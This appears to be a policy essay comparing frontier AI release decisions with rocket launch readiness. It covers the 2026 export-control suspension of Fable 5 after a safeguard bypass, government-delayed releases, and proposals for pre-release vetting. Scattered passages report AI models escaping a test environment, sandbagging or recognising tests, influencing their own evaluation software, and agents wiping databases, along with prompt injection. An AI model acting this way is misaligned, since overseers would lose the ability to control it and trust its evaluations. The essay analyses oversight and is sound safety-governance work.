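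Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Sexton, the administration officials who learned of this had not taken part in the earlier safety tests.

Trump administration officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that one of them later blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness", saying it had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

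At 5:21 p.m. that day, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company it needs a licence for a particular export, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports to military-intelligence users in certain countries, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology. He said military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

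The licence requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone that day. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow way around the safeguards should not be enough to justify recalling a widely used product, and that the same standard would halt almost every new frontier model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

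On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he ended the 18-day controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Under the same terms, Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do this or if circumstances changed.

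The company had also trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described tests in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could write the same attack code. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

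Anthropic had an interest in describing the problem as minor. Administration officials maintained that the technique had unlocked the full abilities of the more dangerous model, but they did not publish an evaluation that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). If CAISI did consider the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, the ban is hard to explain.

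The legal basis was also doubtful. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the exporter "releases" the technology to that person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users receive answers without seeing its weights or source code, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival might collect enough answers to train a copy. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the same rules exempt finished software from this kind of control even though experts can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

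Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask which criteria had led to the ban, whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard, what would end the restriction, and who would decide (Members of Congress, 2026). A launch controller could answer the same questions about a halted countdown. The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the law's procedure for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Kessler later said that an "is informed" letter required no review by other agencies.

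The directive shows that the US government can withdraw a model within hours, and that a developer may not know whose approval it needs. If the person close to Anthropic was right, one group of officials cleared Fable 5 and another shut it down three days after launch.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from two White House offices and was the first of its kind before an American company's launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, though Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

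The public release came 13 days later, after the government gave permission. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw a product. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The order did not authorise mandatory clearance, but the threat of export controls can have a similar effect.

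### The courts

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

A court order could forbid work at several companies at once, which would address Anthropic's objection that pausing alone leaves less careful developers in front. The order would not bind developers in other countries, though. People can also ask a court to restore access to a model. In June, Legion Legaltech challenged the Fable 5 directive in federal court, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

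### Licences for private rockets

A private company cannot launch an orbital rocket from the United States without a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The licence protects the public, and Congress has largely barred the agency from regulating the safety of people on board. The FAA limits expected public casualties to 1 in 10,000 per launch. It normally has 180 days to decide on an application, but one licence can cover many launches.

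*Mission readiness*, the older rule for reusable rockets in the Code of Federal Regulations, required a formal review to brief a designated person on any unresolved safety issues and on the readiness of the vehicle, the launch and landing sites and the staff, including rehearsal results. In 2021 the FAA introduced new rules, Part 450, and gave companies with existing licences five years to switch.

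Part 450 is less specific about meetings. An operator must have procedures for assessing whether the vehicle, sites, safety staff and equipment are ready, and whether the operator is ready to carry out its accident plan. The procedures may include a readiness meeting shortly before flight, and the operator must state its criteria for proceeding. A separate section requires flight commit criteria, which are the conditions that must hold before launch, including weather limits.

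The company still makes the final "go" decision, but the FAA can punish it for departing from its approved procedures. In 2024 the agency proposed fining SpaceX $175,000 for skipping a required readiness poll two hours before a 2023 satellite launch. A licence does not physically prevent a launch. In December 2020 SpaceX launched a Starship prototype without showing that the danger from a possible blast was within the limits. During the investigation that followed, the FAA made the company suspend tests that could endanger the public.

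### The powers compared

| Body | Informed | Advise | Delay | Forbid | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reviews launches; no halt made public |
| Anthropic's board and trust, under its policy | Yes, usually after executives approve | Yes | Only by withholding a required approval | Only by withholding a required approval | No veto made public |
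| US and UK testing institutes | If the developer agrees | Yes | No | No | Tested Fable 5 before release |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Within the EU | Within the EU | No ban made public |
| California | Yes | No | No | No | Reporting duties since January 2026 |
| New York | From 2027 | No | No | No | None yet |
| White House, under the June order | If the developer agrees | Yes | By request | No | GPT-5.6 held to a limited preview for 13 days |
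| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Through CAISI's tests | Yes | Yes | Access by foreign nationals | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 18 days |
| Courts | Through a lawsuit | No | By court order | By court order | November suit filed |
| FAA, for private rockets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every licensed launch |

Only the FAA routinely uses a power to stop a launch or release before it happens. In the United States, AI developers can release a model without permission, but they may then lose access to their market without a published reason.

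### Mandatory vetting before release

Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, proposes replacing this arrangement with a legal requirement that an independent evaluator decide whether each of the most powerful models is safe to release. A model that failed could not go on sale. He compares this with the checks on cars, medicines and nuclear technology. He also wants reasons published as far as possible, time limits on any decision to block, early access for people who defend critical infrastructure, and a budget of at least $100 million a year for CAISI.

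Anthropic has also proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail tests. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a weaker government role. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and developers would have to publish its findings and their response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

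That deadline is meant to prevent delay, a serious problem when companies release models every few months or weeks and some regulators take years. But it lets a developer treat the lack of an answer as a "go". Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal, that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. The FAA instead makes a rocket company wait until it has a licence, which is safer but means longer waits for industry when the regulator is underfunded. Either rule would work better if small updates did not need a new evaluation, as OpenAI's proposal allows.

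A shortage of expertise is harder to fix with money. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of human control or AI's ability to improve itself, two of the dangers OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate. The government would also depend on developers for access to models and for much of the technical talent, so the companies could shape their own tests. This is a good reason to start with cyberattacks and biological weapons, where evaluators already have tests. Even those tests left some doubt about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

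The Fable 5 directive is evidence for both sides of the argument about political misuse. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way. Nobody has shown that the officials acted out of hostility, but without published criteria they could not easily disprove it. Any administration could be tempted to misuse a permanent power to block releases. Sexton replies that the White House already has such a power in practice, and the events of June support him. A law could at least require officials to give evidence and reasons that a court could check.

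One alternative is to have private auditors, licensed by the government, do the work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. This might keep politics out of the testing, but the same cabinet member who banned Fable 5 would decide whether to suspend a model. Developers would also pay their own auditors, which could make the auditors lenient. Sexton's main criticism is that the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should go ahead.

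OpenAI also wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, which would spare developers from following several sets of rules. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws quickly, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests. California could then stop receiving reports on the risks of internal use before any federal office was ready to take them.

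## How far a model release resembles a launch

AI companies have an equivalent for most of the steps in a NASA launch, although some of them match poorly.

| Part of a launch | Nearest equivalent for a model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Flight readiness review | OpenAI's reviews before staff use and before release; Google DeepMind's reviews of safety cases | Close |
| Launch commit criterion | Capability threshold | Weak, because somebody has to judge whether a model has reached it |
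| Waiver | A change to the company's policy | Weak, because a waiver leaves the rule in place |
| Signature certifying readiness | Approval by named executives, such as the two at Anthropic | Close, though fewer people sign |
| Final poll | No public equivalent | None |
| Abort | Withdrawing a hosted model or halting a research job | Close for hosted models, none for published weights |

A waiver records who approved an exception to a rule. Anthropic has tended to change the rule instead, as it did eight days before announcing Claude Opus 4. It publishes a list of these changes, but later models no longer have to meet the old requirement.

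Without a poll, someone who has a doubt but can't cite a rule may never be asked about it. Under its current policy, Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, offers more than one person to report to and promises to protect them from retaliation. A similar system would not have helped Roger Boisjoly, because no written limit covered cold seals. Anthropic's staff can also criticise a draft risk report, and the directors receive their comments, but the company does not publish a new report with every release.

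OpenAI has built the closest equivalent to a launch abort. Its *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that covers every research job in which a model produces output, and that stops the output if the system itself fails. Under rules OpenAI announced in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the job. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. However, OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out, so an agent could keep working for about an hour before anyone orders a halt, which takes 35 seconds.

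### The point of no return

Nobody could shut off the shuttle's solid boosters once they had lit. Publishing a model's weights is just as final, because anyone can keep a copy. Releasing a model that runs on the developer's own computers is less final than a launch, because the developer can withdraw it. OpenAI began replacing its flattering GPT-4o update after four days, and Anthropic shut off Fable 5 on the day the government restricted it.

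A gate at release may also come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing just before release suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. A powerful model could do harm before release if thieves took the weights, employees misused it, or the model pursued unintended goals and sabotaged the company's research. METR considers training a model harder to reverse than using it, because thieves can steal the weights even when nobody is running the model. The company could delete the weights while it has the only copies, but it would lose a very expensive product.

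Later events support METR's main point. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. METR has since studied unreleased models directly. In one exercise, described in Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil Claude and looking for a way to start a rogue deployment there.

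Spaceflight is also dangerous before launch. On 27 January 1967 three Apollo astronauts died in a fire during a test on the launch pad. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal that borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends starting risk management before a model's final training run, partly because an early start reduces the burden.

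### Limits set in advance

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks is a good example of a limit that worked. On 7 August 2026, more than a year after defining the threshold, the company judged that its unreleased Astra model might have reached it and added more monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. A launch controller can compare a temperature with a limit in seconds, while OpenAI took 25 days to reach a firm conclusion, although it took precautions before it was certain.

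eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. This goes further than OpenAI's August announcement, which called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Either way, the company needed new rules in under three years.

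Anthropic is more doubtful about setting limits early. It writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The second problem does not arise with rocket parts such as O-rings, which behave the same way whether or not they are being tested.

Thiokol's engineers had not tested Challenger's joints across the full range of temperatures either, and could not say how far below 53°F was safe. But they could have learned more by testing joints at lower temperatures. Running more of the same tests on an AI model is less useful if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test.

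### What a clean record proves

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight had the same chance of disaster, *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − *p*)^24. This stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 12 percent, so nobody could rule out a risk of 1 in 9 per flight with 95 percent confidence from the flight record alone.

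AI companies can collect far more data. If a model has a million independent conversations without a particular failure, the same calculation puts the chance of that failure in any one conversation below about 3 in a million. This is good evidence about ordinary mistakes, if somebody would have noticed them, but weak evidence about the next model or about attackers, who keep looking for a method that works.

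The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a similar objection in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, 2025). He applies Diane Vaughan's phrase to companies that increasingly trust the output of language models, especially in agents that can act for a user. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful or drop human checks. Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison (2025), who quotes him in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wonders whether anyone will care before prompt injection causes serious economic harm.

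Rehberger is right that NASA was reassured by earlier flights, but he overstates how clear the warning about cold was, since the worst nozzle erosion had occurred on a warm day. NASA's reviewers also had calculations and laboratory tests, although these were poor.

His examples from AI include agents that formatted hard drives or wiped a company's live database. These incidents are warnings, but they don't show that a particular company's standards fell over time, which is what Vaughan's phrase means. His better evidence is that companies sell agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their computers. daily.dev's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a summary of his essay, names Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that acknowledge such weaknesses.

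### Delay while rivals continue

Waiting for a warmer day would have made Challenger's launch safer regardless of what anyone else did. Delaying a model's release may improve safety less, because a rival could release something similar in the meantime. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some training while Anthropic saw no need to pause.

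OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs. The delay could make an accident at OpenAI less likely, but not one at Anthropic. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay published under the name Moonshot Safety, argues from the Moon race that a developer can pause and still win. According to the essay, NASA halted Apollo for 20 months after the 1967 fire and still reached the Moon, while the Soviet Union did not stop after its own failures and never got there.

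After the Apollo 1 fire in January 1967, NASA stopped only its crewed flights, and it launched three uncrewed Apollo missions before astronauts flew again in October 1968. The Soviet Union kept its cosmonauts on the ground for 18 months after Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1 in April 1967. Since both countries paused crewed flights, the Moon race is poor evidence of what happens when only one side pauses.

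OpenAI now wants developers to pause under the same rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, describes a proposal under which companies would agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. A company that waited would fall less far behind, as long as its rivals kept to the agreement. But OpenAI has not proposed an exact first limit or a way to pass it. Without an agreement, a company can still follow the rules it recommends for everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic should try very hard to do at least that.

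### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI lists "iterative deployment" among the foundations of its Preparedness Framework. This means releasing systems in stages and learning from how people use them. Users do things that testers don't think of, and a company can discover a fault while the consequences are still small. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could see within three days that its tests had missed a serious problem.

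A model's early users may not be typical. If a company starts with trusted customers, few of them will try to misuse the model, so a trouble-free preview is weak evidence about what criminals would do with it. Some harms may also take months to appear, and by then the company may have released another model.

NASA also learned about the shuttle's faults by flying it. Inspectors found a burnt seal after the second flight, more than four years before the Challenger accident, but NASA kept flying. Gradual release of a model is useful only if someone with the power to stop the next step examines the results first.

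An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues for relying less on certainty before deployment. It argues that solving alignment definitively could take many years, that developers cannot count on waiting that long, and that they can probably "muddle through" without a deep understanding of their systems. If so, repeated checks and corrections would matter more than one final decision. But the essay's view is a forecast, and the approach offers little protection if the first serious failure is irreversible.

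### Arguments from Apollo and Challenger

The Moonshot Safety essay calls for an independent body that could halt a model at each level of ability until it met criteria set in advance. The essay also says outside evaluators should have at least 60 business days, or 12 weeks, with each frontier model. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. Under a 12-week minimum, developers would have to release models less often or have several under review at once.

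NASA had planned to test the lunar module in Earth orbit before sending astronauts to the Moon. When the module ran late, NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one. This may have been a good decision, but it contradicts the essay's description of Apollo as a programme that skipped no steps and never changed a milestone to suit the schedule. The essay also compares the proposed independent body to a flight director, who was a NASA official working inside the programme. NASA's history therefore supports giving somebody the power to stop more strongly than it supports putting that person outside the organisation.

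Some of the essay's claims about Anthropic also need correcting:

- **The next safety level.** The essay criticises Anthropic for not defining ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, as it had promised in 2023. Anthropic never published the full definition, but it withdrew the promise in March 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. In the same update it described some abilities that would require more than ASL-3 protection.
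- **Security research.** The essay treats a plan to select one to three "moonshot" projects as the company's most concrete short-term promise on security. Anthropic announced on 2 April 2026 that it had launched the projects and set more detailed goals for them.
- **The burden of proof.** The essay puts the burden on those who want to wait. Anthropic's written rules had required the company to make a case for safety since October 2024, though critics can reasonably doubt how strictly it applied them.

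The essay's most useful example is Claude Opus 4.6, which helped debug the software Anthropic was using to evaluate it. Anthropic disclosed this and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way. The essay also says, without giving a source, that nobody independently checked the affected software. Its proposal for a separate team to do such checks is sensible either way.

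Outside checking has increased since the essay appeared. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that have begun to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This gives them better access, but access does not necessarily give an assessor the power to stop a release.

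In *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster* (2025), Lee Pike uses Challenger to ask what might force the AI industry to reform. He imagines a faulty medical device, a series of smaller failures that angers the public, or a breakdown that spreads through power grids or air traffic control. He would rather apply existing safety standards for aircraft and medical software to AI before any of this happens.

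Pike writes that NASA ignored engineers' warnings before the Challenger disaster, but the top officials who approved the launch had never heard the warnings from Thiokol's engineers. He also credits the disaster with resetting NASA's approach to risk. It did lead to reforms, but managers had undone many of them by the time NASA lost Columbia.

### Copying high-reliability organisations

Researchers call nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers high-reliability organisations because they run dangerous systems with very few accidents. In *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard* (2023), Raymond Arnold wants AI companies to become more like them but doubts that the companies can do it quickly. He found few good examples to copy. Hospitals began trying to make this change in 2007, and a group of five in Iowa reported an improvement that took eight years, though Arnold was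 not sure whether to believe such claims.

Hospitals can also usually see when they have harmed a patient, while an AI company may get no such clear signal before a catastrophe. It may also find it hard to stop. Arnold points out that during a long pause, managers must find other work for their staff, who may fear for their jobs or leave for a competitor.

One reader of the essay suggested letting any employee stop unsafe work, as some industries do. Arnold called this his dream but thought it was several steps away. Another reader described highly trained scientists in a laboratory for dangerous viruses who put off replacing the filters in their protective suits because nothing bad had happened yet. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates why strict rules may not be enough.

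Hollander, who has worked on testing computer chips and self-driving cars, considers those industries a better comparison because they also build new and complicated products. In his account, which he admits is slightly idealised, these companies often have more testers than designers and reward the testers for finding important faults. They may first let a car drive only in certain areas, weather and hours, then relax these limits as they gather evidence. Top managers can therefore choose a restricted release instead of a yes or no. AI companies already do something similar when they limit a model to approved customers. But a car company can list roads and types of weather more easily than an AI company can list everything people might ask a model to do.

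### A hypothetical release

Suppose a company tests a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It treats a score below 40 as safe and one above 70 as unsafe, and the model scores 55. The release is due tomorrow. One experienced tester thinks the model was holding back during the test, but has no measurements to prove it.

Suppose also that a two-week delay would cost $50 million and that a serious attack using the model would cause $10 billion in damage. The delay is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of such an attack by more than half a percentage point. Nobody, including the tester, can show whether it would, so the outcome depends on the company's default rule.

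If the rule is to stop, the tester doesn't need numbers, and the company holds the model back until better tests show it is safe. That could take a long time, and managers would be tempted to raise the safe limit from 40 to 60. Stopping the release doesn't protect the company's own systems if staff keep using the model, so if the tester is right, internal use should stop too.

If the rule is to add safeguards and release, the company treats the model as if it had scored above 70, blocking requests for attack code and giving only approved customers full access. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* that OpenAI was planning along these lines in December 2025, when it began assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk. This approach handles the uncertain score well but doesn't adequately address the tester's concern, because filters on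 users' requests may not stop a model that hides its abilities and acts on its own. If the safeguards are not ready by tomorrow, the company has to delay anyway.

If the chief executive decides, the company will probably release the model, because the cost of delay is known, the score is below the unsafe level, and the objection is only an impression. Thiokol's managers recommended launching Challenger after a similar argument. The advantage of executive judgement is that it can respond to the tester's objection, which no written rule anticipated. The chief executive could ask what evidence would settle it and order another test overnight. But a different executive might not ask, or might hear about the objection only from a manager who wants to meet the deadline.

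The choice should also depend on the kind of release. If the company will host the model, it could start with a few customers and decide beforehand, in writing, which findings would make it withdraw access. If it plans to publish the weights, it won't be able to withdraw them, so the tester's doubt is a much stronger reason to wait.
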